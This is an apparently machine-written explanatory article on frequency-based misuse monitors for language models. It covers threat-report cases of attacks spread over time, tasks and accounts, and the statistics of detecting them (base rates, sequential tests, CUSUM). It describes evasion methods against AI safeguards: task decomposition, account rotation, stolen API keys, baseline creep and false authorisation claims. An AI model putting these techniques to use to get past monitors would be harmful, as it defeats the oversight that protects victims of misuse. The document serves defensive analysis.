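# Frequency-based safety triggers and misuse spread over time, tasks and accounts

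## What is a frequency-based safety trigger, and why can spreading misuse thin defeat it?

A frequency-based safety trigger is a rule that acts when suspicious events exceed a set number or rate, or when activity departs too far from the baseline that a monitor treats as normal. The rule may lock an account, slow a service down or send a case to a human reviewer. Websites use such triggers against password guessing, banks against money laundering, and network operators against intruders. Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use these triggers against people who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

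All of these triggers respond to misuse that is concentrated in one period, task or account. Someone who spreads the same harm over a longer time, several tasks or several accounts puts less of it in each, and may never set off a trigger.

### The parts of a trigger

A frequency-based trigger has an event that the monitor scores, a unit whose events it counts, a window of time over which it counts them, and a threshold or baseline. For example, a US government security standard, which appears in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, requires an organisation to limit consecutive invalid logon attempts (the event) by a user (the unit) during a defined period (the window) to a defined number (the threshold).

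NIST, the US standards agency, also requires in its authentication guidelines that a service disable an authenticator (such as a password or a device that generates codes) after at most 100 consecutive failures with it on one account. The number is a compromise, because 100 guesses at a six-digit code give an intruder about a 1 in 10,000 chance, while a very low limit would push more legitimate users into account recovery. NIST also recommends resetting the count to zero after a successful login, so the window has no fixed length and runs from one success to the next.

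Judging whether a request to a language model is risky is harder than detecting a failed login, so a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) estimates how dangerous each request or answer looks, and the trigger counts the high estimates. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for developers, the company grades requests by risk, warns an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high grades, and cuts off access if the requests continue. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, scores customers on the frequency and severity of harmful content, and gives extra weight to repeated attempts to get round a model's safeguards. In June 2026 OpenAI told users that a high volume of recent risky requests could lead to extra checks on every request from the account, even on unrelated subjects.

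The unit over which a trigger counts activity matters a great deal. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation can lose access if suspicious activity exceeds the threshold. If the organisation attaches a separate identifier to each of its end users, OpenAI can suspend just the one user instead. Other triggers might count by request, by session (one continuous conversation or run of an AI agent), by account, or over the entire service. Ten risky requests in an hour stand out on one account but not across a service with millions of users.

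*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor somewhat differently, by which part of the record it reads, when it checks, how it scores, and the score at which it raises a flag. This scheme covers one interaction at a time, while a frequency-based trigger also carries information from one interaction to the next.

### Why not set the threshold very low?

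If misuse stays under a limit, the natural response is to lower the limit. How far it can be lowered depends on the monitor's recall, which is the share of real misuse it catches, and its false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate activity it wrongly flags.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The monitor catches 90 harmful sessions. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alerts. Of the 10,089 alerts in total, under 1% are real. In general, if *p* is the harmful share of all sessions, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate:

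share of alerts that are real = *p·r* / (*p·r* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Even perfect recall would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half the alerts to be real at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

People who judge a test by its accuracy tend to overlook *p*, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied this to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using a hypothetical office with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate near 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine.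 Axelsson argued from studies of industrial plants that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false, but acknowledged that nobody had tested this for intrusion detection.

The same arithmetic applies to monitors of language models. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on simulated campaigns (all the activity that belongs to one harmful effort) hidden among 100 times as much legitimate traffic. The best conventional monitor caught 55% of the campaigns while refusing 1.47% of legitimate conversations. On a million conversations a day, that is close to 15,000 wrongful refusals. Pramod and colleagues allow a false positive rate of up to 10% when they compare monitors. That is fine for ranking monitors on a benchmark, where misuse is common, but on a million conversations a day it would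 mean up to 100,000 false alerts.

A provider can pass alerts to a second automated check before any person looks at them, as Microsoft does. This helps to the extent that the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

The other remedy is to wait for more than one alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals. To see why waiting helps, suppose a monitor flags 1% of legitimate sessions at random and an innocent account holds 20 sessions in a week. A rule that acts on the first flag would hit about 18% of such accounts, while one that acts on the third would hit about 0.1%. An account with 20 openly harmful sessions, each with a 90% chance of a flag, would still almost surely reach three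 flags.

Real false positives cluster on particular accounts. A security professional who tests networks will draw flags week after week, and OpenAI acknowledges that its thresholds occasionally catch legitimate research and defensive work. Counting flags still makes the trigger much more accurate, but the rule tolerates two flags, so misuse that draws no more than two does not set it off.

### Four ways to dilute the evidence

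A campaign of twenty harmful sessions trips the three-flag rule if the sessions all come from one account in one week. The same campaign may not trip it if the evidence is spread across more accounts or a longer period.

The simplest way to thin out misuse is to spread it over time. At two sessions a week, the campaign lasts ten weeks and never raises more than two flags in a week, so the trigger's window closes before enough flags accumulate. A ten-week window would catch the campaign, but an innocent account would have 200 sessions in that time, and about a third of innocent accounts would collect at least three false flags. Raising the threshold to eight flags brings the share of innocent accounts that set off the trigger back to about 0.1%, and the campaign still exceeds the threshold with about eighteen flags. A defender can therefore catch misuse that is spread only over time, provided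 they can keep longer records and accept a later alarm.

Task splitting, which papers call a decomposition attack, is harder to deal with. It divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, so the part of the trigger that fails is the scored event. If each piece has a 5% chance of being flagged instead of 90%, twenty pieces produce three or more flags only about 8% of the time, even in a single week on a single account. The trigger may have too few flags to count even when its window, unit and threshold are all well chosen.

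Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, using Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The classifier had to distinguish pieces of dangerous questions from pieces of acceptable ones, one prompt at a time. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.76 after training on examples of the attack. Llama Guard 3 is small and by now old, so these scores illustrate the mechanism but are a weaker guide to how well current monitors perform.

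Distributed misuse divides one harmful effort among several sessions or accounts. When the effort is spread across accounts, counting flags per account fails. If ten accounts have only two sessions each, no account can reach three flags, however long the window. OpenAI makes a similar point in its advice to developers, warning that blocking individual users works only if they cannot simply open new accounts.

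Counting flags across the whole service doesn't make the trigger work either. A million sessions a day produce about 10,000 false flags, and chance moves that total up or down by about 100, so eighteen more flags would not be noticeable. Counting by campaign, a unit between the account and the service, is more useful. This requires linking, which means deciding that separate sessions or accounts probably belong to the same campaign.

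Spreading misuse across accounts can make it much harder to detect. In 2026 tests by Brown and colleagues, a monitor that caught essentially all tasks split within one conversation caught only about 20% of tasks split across accounts. Each account's share of the work also looked like ordinary engineering, so the low detection rate was probably due to the way tasks were split as well as the change of accounts.

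Baseline creep, a gradual change in what a monitor treats as normal, affects triggers that compare activity with the past. For example, a rule might act when a week's activity exceeds the average of the previous four weeks by 50%. Activity that grows by 10% a week always sits about 26% above that average, so it never trips the rule, even though the comparison works as designed. After half a year, the activity stands at twelve times its starting level. Axelsson listed this among the problems of detectors that learn what is normal by themselves, because an attacker can train them to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Legitimate customers who take up a new tool also shift the baseline, and misuse that would once have stood out may then fit inside it.

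### Stateless and stateful monitors

How much of the diluted evidence a defender can recover depends on what the monitor keeps. A stateless monitor judges each request or conversation alone and keeps nothing afterward, while a stateful monitor uses evidence it kept from earlier activity to judge new activity. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes the mismatch that statelessness creates, in which an AI agent starts afresh every session but the person using it carries the results forward.

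Researchers used 336 scenarios, drawn from real ChatGPT conversations and simulated attacks, to test a detector that judged each session separately. Its flags were right 96.2% of the time, but it caught only 44.6% of the harmful cases. The 96.2% figure depends heavily on the test set, which the researchers balanced between harmful and harmless cases. If half the cases were harmful, the false positive rate was about 1.8%. With one harmful case in 10,000, the same detector would be right about once in 400 alerts.

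A login limit falls between the two types, as does any trigger that only counts the flags from a stateless classifier. The count records how many flags were raised in the past, but not the content. That is enough to catch repeated failures of one sort, but not pieces that raised no flag. In an example from Isak and Dressman, a login form and some code that sends email both have ordinary uses, and they become suspicious only when seen together.

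*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, argues that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests, so the company has to keep prompts for a time and analyse them together. In September 2026, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added that analysing each interaction separately and then deleting it immediately is not enough against the most sophisticated misuse. These claims call for some caution because Anthropic was defending a retention policy that many of its customers found hard to accept, but the arithmetic of dilution supports the company on this point.

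A monitor that remembers earlier queries can also fail. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues tried one that read only a user's most recent queries, fewer than 100 of them. It worked when about half the queries were harmful, but failed when many innocent queries lay between the harmful ones, because the earlier evidence had dropped out of the window before the later evidence arrived. A second version, which kept the most suspicious queries from the user's whole history, performed better. Both versions assume that the provider can trace every query to one user. Isak and Dressman also assume this, since they accumulate evidence by user ID, and they leave attackers who switch accounts to future work.

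## Is AI misuse really being spread across sessions and accounts?

AI misuse is being spread across sessions and accounts, and AI companies have published evidence of it, but the evidence is uneven. Firms that copy other companies' models use thousands of fraudulent accounts. Some propagandists, weapons developers and hackers have divided their work to hide it. In other cases, including two large espionage campaigns, the users split up their work for reasons that may have had little to do with hiding it. Many of the criminals whose prompts researchers have recovered made little effort to hide.

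### Two espionage campaigns

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers built software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the software kept track of the whole attack so that Claude did not have to. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests.

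This was task splitting, and it worked long enough to start the campaign. But the attackers did not spread the work thinly over time. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second, and Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Anthropic banned accounts over the next ten days as it found them. It has not said how many there were, so this case is poor evidence about spreading misuse across accounts.

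A second operation targeted roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, attributes it to Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They extracted students' personal data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's production systems, and took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The group ran separate, parallel lines of work for intrusions, reconnaissance, malware and the search for unknown flaws in security products. A lead agent divided jobs among many subagents. Target lists and stolen passwords passed from one session to the next in saved files.

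That is a fair description of how to defeat a stateless monitor, but Anthropic doesn't say that the group had this in mind. The split could also be ordinary practice, since engineering teams divide work by speciality and AI agents routinely keep notes in files. The monitor loses the context either way, but intent matters more once the defender learns to join the pieces. An operator who splits work out of habit may then carry on as before, while one who splits it to hide will probably try smaller pieces.

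### Splitting work to hide it

Anthropic's September report names several groups that, in the company's judgement, divided their work to hide it. One is a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. According to Anthropic, the cell concealed what the software was for and spread the work over several sessions so that no single session would show the whole aim. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the cell through its own investigations and banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

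Anthropic makes the same general statement about its weapons cases as a whole, that the actors split work across sessions to conceal it, but it gives details only for the Yemeni case. A Russian team building an attack-drone swarm had nine accounts, but eight of them did only ordinary freelance work, so the misuse was not spread across accounts.

The case of an Iranian malware developer is closer to a field test of whether splitting tasks works. The developer used free accounts across 16 organisations, each with a single operator, to build surveillance tools and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. When the developer broke the projects into innocent-looking web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions, the safeguards worked less consistently. This is consistent with the laboratory results on task splitting,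 but the size of the effect is unknown because Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments. The developer used Claude to build and test the tools, not to run live attacks with them.

In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Their program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, an average of three to four per account. A rule that counted batches per account would need a very low threshold to detect this activity.

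Anthropic says that the operator rotated accounts to evade "platform limits and detection", but platform limits may include the usage caps that apply to every subscriber, so it is unclear how much of the rotation was meant to avoid detection. Repeating a fixed format across accounts makes them easier to link, and Anthropic has since built detection around the operation's habits. Videos that matched the operation's output appeared on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, with no sign that they reached a wider audience.

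A French-speaking hacktivist spread misuse across other people's accounts by rotating among stolen API keys, the codes that software uses to identify itself to an AI service. The hacktivist collected keys that companies had left exposed in public places. Over a month, the campaign pursued 42 targets in and around European politics, broke into at least 14, and produced a dark-web service where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. Stolen keys make a frequency-based trigger less effective because they split the count among unrelated customers and blend the misuse into each customer's legitimate traffic. Anthropic describes this second advantage as "cover".

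### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The largest numbers come from distillation, training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Illicit distillation means doing it covertly to a competitor's model, and it takes an enormous number of questions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of under 700 exchanges per account.

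By September the totals had grown. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and said that Alibaba had used the transcripts to help train its Qwen models. For four campaigns the company published enough figures to work out roughly how much each account sent:

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges or requests | Period | Average per account per day |
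| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | one day | about 850 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | ten days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | ten days | about 6 |

(The Moonshot row covers requests from its own customers, which it silently passed to Claude, keeping at least some of the answers for training.)

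A limit on each account's volume might have caught Alibaba's accounts, but it would not have worked against Moonshot's, since a programmer with a coding agent can send six requests in a few minutes. The averages are rough, and accounts that Anthropic banned early pull them down, so a typical account probably sent more on the days it was in use.

Evading detection was only one reason for using so many accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory needs false accounts to use it, and replacements when Anthropic bans them. Anthropic thought that DeepSeek balanced its traffic across accounts partly for speed and reliability and partly to avoid detection. One reseller network was more clearly trying to avoid detection. It ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make the distillation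 harder to spot.

Anthropic detected the distillers because their accounts behaved alike. It describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all directed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and followed the same timing. To work out who was behind each campaign, Anthropic compared network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that served Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, and Anthropic now tries to attribute such traffic to an organisation instead of dealing with accounts one at a time.

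These cases show that an organisation with money can get thousands of accounts and keep replacing them. They are weaker evidence about the kind of misuse that worries safety researchers most. Distilling a model takes a great many similar exchanges, while someone who wants help with one dangerous experiment might need a few dozen dissimilar requests. The distillation cases provide no evidence that a provider would notice those requests among a reseller network's other traffic.

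In one biological case in the September report, an account that looked like a single user was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a complete grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers in its biological cases meant harm. But an account-level count fails here in the opposite way from the Bangladeshi case, because it adds up many people's work and one customer's hour becomes a small part of the total.

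### Many accounts, many people

An operation often uses several accounts only because several people work on it. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked Iranian surveillance units. One unit used Claude to build tools such as a malicious browser extension, and the other used it to build an interface and analyse social networks. Both units fed the same central case-management system. Anthropic describes them as two offices with different jobs, and nothing in its description suggests that they divided the work to evade monitoring.

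OpenAI's reports describe a good deal of misuse spread across accounts. OpenAI banned a coordinated network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to a scam operation in Cambodia, whose workers may have included trafficking victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers another network, which ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a fraudulent job-application scheme in which core operators automated the writing of résumés, while probable contractors filled in the applications and asked when they would be paid. Scam workers and contractors would presumably have separate accounts even if OpenAI had no monitors.

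Influence operations are harder to classify. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts from Russia that promoted a self-described expert community in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts whose users had ChatGPT polish internal work reports that discussed operational security. These people certainly wanted to hide, but they may have been hiding from the social networks where they posted under false names, rather than dividing prompts to get past OpenAI.

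Some operators use accounts one after another. After OpenAI banned a Philippine marketing company that was flooding TikTok and Facebook with political comments, the company apparently tried several times to come back. OpenAI recognised it from technical and behavioural signs. Otherwise, each return would have reset every per-account count to zero, and the company would have got the benefit of spreading misuse across accounts without running two at once.

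Some harmful work already consists of small, routine steps. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used a single Claude account to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and prepare tender documents, in order to buy restricted goods for Russian government and defence customers. The manager hid the final buyer from suppliers but had no need to split up the task to disguise it from Claude. Anthropic calls this kind of activity particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

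Shared content does not prove that two clusters of accounts belong to the same operation. OpenAI once found that an account in one Chinese influence operation had posted the same images as accounts in another, but judged this insufficient to establish a connection. A provider that links accounts on weak evidence would merge separate campaigns and include innocent customers who happen to share a reseller or a template.

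### The attackers' own logs

Provider reports cover only what a provider noticed. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by the network company Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, relies on evidence from the attackers' side. AI coding tools leave logs of prompts on the machines where people run them, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that hackers had accidentally exposed such logs online. The logs record what attackers asked for, even if no provider noticed.

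Cisco Talos found actors who spread risky work across several sessions and files, and judged this an effective way to get around the models' safeguards. Its main example is Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit that ran campaigns over several months without supervision, from reconnaissance to lasting access. The toolkit divided an attack among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written playbooks, and no agent had the full objective. The operators succeeded in a series of break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and the researchers saw little or no resistance from the models. Honest developers also build such systems from specialised agents, but these operators worded the agents' tasks to avoid refusals, so the researchers' view that the design was meant to evade safeguards is fairly convincing.

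Press coverage focused on task splitting, and *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) opened with it. In the study itself, splitting was one of several methods. A simpler method was often enough, which was to tell the model that the user owned the target or had permission to test it. One novice got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and the model began to object only after it had delivered the basic functions. The novice already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to use it with.

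Some of the activity was highly concentrated. A Chinese-speaking operator had an AI assistant perform more than 4,200 actions in two sessions, and obtained recordings from live surveillance-camera services without an account. Another operator, who may have been a legitimate security tester at least part of the time, left 64 sessions in which a model issued more than 500 commands. People have little reason to split up a request if they can get this much without doing so.

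If that is right, the amount of splitting in recorded cases depends partly on how weak the safeguards were, and it should rise as safeguards improve. The Iranian malware developer fits this pattern, since blunt requests mostly failed and fragmented ones did better. But attackers can also switch to a different model. One actor that Cisco Talos followed met refusals while looking for flaws in a Telegram app, then moved to an uncensored model and made quick progress.

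The logs are also biased toward people careless enough to leave files exposed and toward tools that store logs on the user's machine. A log from one machine can show that its owner worked in many sessions, but would miss whatever the owner or a colleague did elsewhere, so the method is much better at finding task splitting than misuse spread across accounts. The sample can't be used to estimate a rate, because Cisco Talos gives neither the size of the collection nor the number of actors, picked its cases to show the breadth of what it had found, and by its own account often could not tell a criminal from a licensed tester.

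### The campaigns nobody caught

Careful attackers are less likely to set off a provider's monitors or leave logs on an open server. The threat reports and the recovered logs therefore both underrepresent the attackers who would be best at spreading their work across sessions and accounts, and combining the two sources does not fix this.

The distortion could be large. Suppose providers have caught 40 campaigns, 30 concentrated and 10 spread across accounts, so a quarter of the known campaigns are spread. If monitors catch 90% of concentrated campaigns, about 33 took place. If monitors catch only 20% of spread campaigns, roughly the rate that Brown and colleagues found in simulations for tasks split across accounts, 50 took place, which is 60% of the true total. If they catch 60% of spread campaigns, the spread share is about a third. The public record doesn't contain enough information to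 choose between these figures.

Providers can miss misuse. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from outside investigators. The closest its report comes to a survey is a review of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, which found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even that review started with institutions Anthropic had reason to watch.

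The companies also choose what to publish, and Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. In its February report, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on AI chips, which it supports. WDBO, a US radio station, noted that the September report appeared while the company was planning to sell shares to the public. Anthropic therefore has reason to emphasize dangerous rivals and capable investigators, but much less reason to disclose that its safeguards did worse on fragmented work, or that the operator of an illicit platform for virologists was back within days of a ban. Those admissions are probably the most reliable parts of the September report.

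Even when a provider catches a campaign, it may see only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and some actors use different AI models at different stages of their work. The virologists' platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would have refused. A network of fake dating apps used Claude to chat with at least 25,000 people, and other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and produce its pictures. In such cases, a provider that linked every account on its own service would still have only part of the evidence. Providers sometimes share what they know. Anthropic found a political propaganda operation in Kenya after OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform.

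## How long does it take to detect a weak signal, and what does linking accounts change?

A monitor that counts flags takes about four times as long to detect an excess that is half as large. A campaign can therefore delay detection by dividing its activity among accounts. If it splits the activity equally among four accounts, detection takes about 16 times as long when the monitor checks each account separately, and about four times as long when it links them. These figures follow from the statistics of random counts.

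### How the wait depends on the size of the excess

Suppose an innocent account draws *b* false flags a day on average, each independently of the others. Over *T* days it collects about *bT* flags. The real total varies by chance, and for independent events the typical variation (the standard deviation) is the square root of the expected total, √(*bT*). Misuse adds *d* flags a day, or *dT* altogether. If the monitor reacts only to an excess of *z* standard deviations, it has to wait until *dT* reaches *z*√(*bT*), which happens at

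*T = z²b/d²*

The excess grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only with the square root of time, so a steady excess eventually becomes detectable. Because *d* is squared, halving it quadruples the wait. A classifier that makes half as many mistakes halves *b*, which also halves the wait.

With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *z* = 4, a single account with four extra flags a day stands out after 16 × 1/16 = 1 day. If the campaign splits those flags evenly among four accounts, each has one extra flag a day, and a monitor that checks each account separately needs 16 days. If the monitor links the accounts and adds up their flags, the excess is four a day again, but the background also adds up to four, so detection takes 16 × 4/16 = 4 days.

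Even with linking, the wait is longer than one day because the pool contains four accounts' worth of false flags. In general, dividing a fixed amount of misuse among *k* accounts multiplies the wait by *k*² if the monitor checks each account separately and by *k* if it pools them. Once the accounts are linked, spreading a campaign over accounts has the same effect on detection as spreading it over time. For example, 16 extra flags are equally detectable on one account over 16 days and on four accounts over four days.

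Linking the wrong accounts removes the advantage. If the pool also includes 12 innocent accounts, the background rises to 16 flags a day and detection takes 16 days, no faster than without linking.

### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that counts follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the counts are small. On a bell curve, an excess of four standard deviations occurs by chance about once in 32,000 tries. In the one-day example, the threshold is five flags, and an innocent account that averages one flag a day will draw five or more about once in 270 days. To make false alarms as rare as they would be on a bell curve, the monitor would have to wait for eight flags in a day. The misused account averages five, so it reaches eight on only 13% of days. The monitor needs about three days of data, rather than one, for a better than even chance of catching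 it.

*T* is the time at which the expected total reaches the threshold, so even for large counts the chance of detection by then is only about one half. Real flags also cluster, as they do on a security tester's account. If clustering makes the variance of the counts three times their mean, the wait triples. Waiting longer reduces random noise but not error in the provider's estimate of *b*. If a provider knows *b* only to within 0.1 flags a day, it can't detect an excess of 0.05 however long the monitor runs.

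Testing more accounts produces more false alarms. At one false alarm in 32,000 tests, a service with a million accounts would wrongly flag about 32 of them each time it tested everyone. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To expect only one false alarm in a million tests, the monitor has to raise *z* from 4 to about 4.75, and detecting an account with one extra flag a day then takes 23 days instead of 16.

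That is manageable, but testing every possible group of accounts is not. A million accounts contain about 4 × 10²² possible groups of four. With a Bonferroni correction for that many tests, *z* is nearly 10, and the pooled wait is about 24 days. The correction is somewhat too strict because the groups overlap, but the search still loses essentially all the benefit of pooling. If other information, such as a shared payment method, has already sorted the accounts into 250,000 groups of four, *z* needs to be only about 4.5 and the wait is five days. Adding up flags across accounts therefore helps little unless we know which accounts belong together.

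### Adding up evidence as it arrives

The calculations so far assume that the monitor picks a period, waits for it to end and then counts. A sequential test updates its verdict with each new observation and stops when it has enough evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald published the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. It compares two explanations of an account's flags, in this case innocence (*b* flags a day) and misuse (*b + d* flags a day):

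1. Start a running total at zero.
2. After each day, work out how much more probable that day's flags are under misuse than under innocence, and add the logarithm of this ratio to the total. For a day with *x* flags, the amount is *x* ln((*b + d*)/*b*) − *d*.
3. If the total reaches an upper threshold, raise an alarm. If it falls to a lower threshold, clear the account. Otherwise wait for another day.

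With *b* and *d* both equal to 1, each day adds 0.69*x* − 1 to the total. A day without flags lowers it by 1, and a day with three raises it by 1.08. Suppose the provider will accept a false alarm on one in 1,000 innocent accounts and a miss on one in ten misused accounts. Wald's approximations then put the thresholds at about 6.8 and −2.3. On average, the test takes about 15 days to decide on a misused account and between seven and eight on an innocent one. A fixed window with the same error rates needs about 24 days for either, because it keeps counting after the answer is clear.

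Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates, sequential or fixed, needs fewer observations on average than Wald's sequential test under either explanation. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and follow the same distribution throughout, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky note in their 2024 survey, *Beyond boundaries*. Even when the average wait is short, an account whose flag rate falls between the two rates being tested may stay undecided for a long time.

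A more serious difficulty for a provider is that Wald's test assumes an account was misused from the start or never. If the monitor never clears accounts, and someone starts to misuse an account after a year of proper use, the account's total will already have sunk to about −112. At an average gain of 0.39 a day, the total would take about 290 days just to climb back to zero.

In 1954 E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which solves this with one change. Whenever the total would fall below zero, CUSUM sets it to zero:

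*new total = max(0, old total + today's evidence)*

There is no lower threshold because the monitor never stops tracking an account. The table shows one account with *b = d* = 1 over eight days.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Evidence | −0.31 | −1.00 | 1.08 | −0.31 | 0.39 | 1.77 | −1.00 | 1.08 |
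| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 2.93 | 1.93 | 3.01 |

CUSUM's total on any day is the sum of the evidence since whichever past day makes that sum largest, or zero if every such sum is negative. It therefore acts as a window whose starting point depends on the data. A monitor that counts in fixed 16-day blocks can split the signal. If misuse adds one flag a day for 16 days, starting halfway through a block, each of the two blocks gets eight extra flags, which is two standard deviations instead of four. A rolling window avoids the split and can perform nearly as well as CUSUM if it is the right length, but the defender has to guess that length in advance.

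### What a low false-alarm rate costs

In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how fast any such detector can be. If γ is the average time the provider requires between false alarms, and *I* is the average evidence per observation once misuse has begun, then for large γ the smallest achievable delay is about

*delay = ln γ / I*

The delay here is an average that assumes the least favourable history before the misuse starts. CUSUM achieves this delay, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure for every γ. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in a language model's output, explains the delay intuitively. Each observation supplies *I* units of evidence on average, and the false-alarm limit requires ln γ units before the detector may stop. The alarm threshold can therefore be ln γ, as in *Window-Limited CUSUM for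 Sequential Change Detection* (2022).

The logarithm is good news for defenders. For an account with one false and one extra flag a day, *I* is 0.39. If the provider allows one false alarm per account every 1,000 days, the delay is about 18 days. One every million days takes about 36, so false alarms that are a thousand times rarer only double the delay. (The earlier waits of 16 and 23 days were shorter because they assumed that the monitor knew when the misuse started, tested once and accepted an even chance of missing it.)

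*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) stresses that the delay is inversely proportional to *I*, so faint changes take a long time to detect. When *d* is small compared with *b*, *I* is about *d*²/2*b*, and Lorden's formula becomes 2*b* ln γ/*d*². This is the formula for counts with 2 ln γ in place of *z*². Halving the excess therefore quadruples the wait in a sequential test too. Linking helps because the evidence from independent accounts adds up. Linking the four accounts in the worked example makes *I* four times as large. If the service has 250,000 such groups and tolerates one false alarm a day among them, the delay is about eight days.

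The provider also has to choose the *d* that CUSUM looks for. A CUSUM set for one extra flag a day gains evidence on average only if the real excess is above 0.44 flags a day. Below that, the total tends to drift back to zero, and an alarm comes only by chance. A provider can run several versions set for different rates, or use a variant that estimates the rate from the data, which Lorden showed to be nearly as fast when false alarms must be rare. But Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) proved in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that the logarithmic law fails if the excess shrinks as the provider tightens its false-alarm limit. The delay can then grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, which makes the detector nearly useless.

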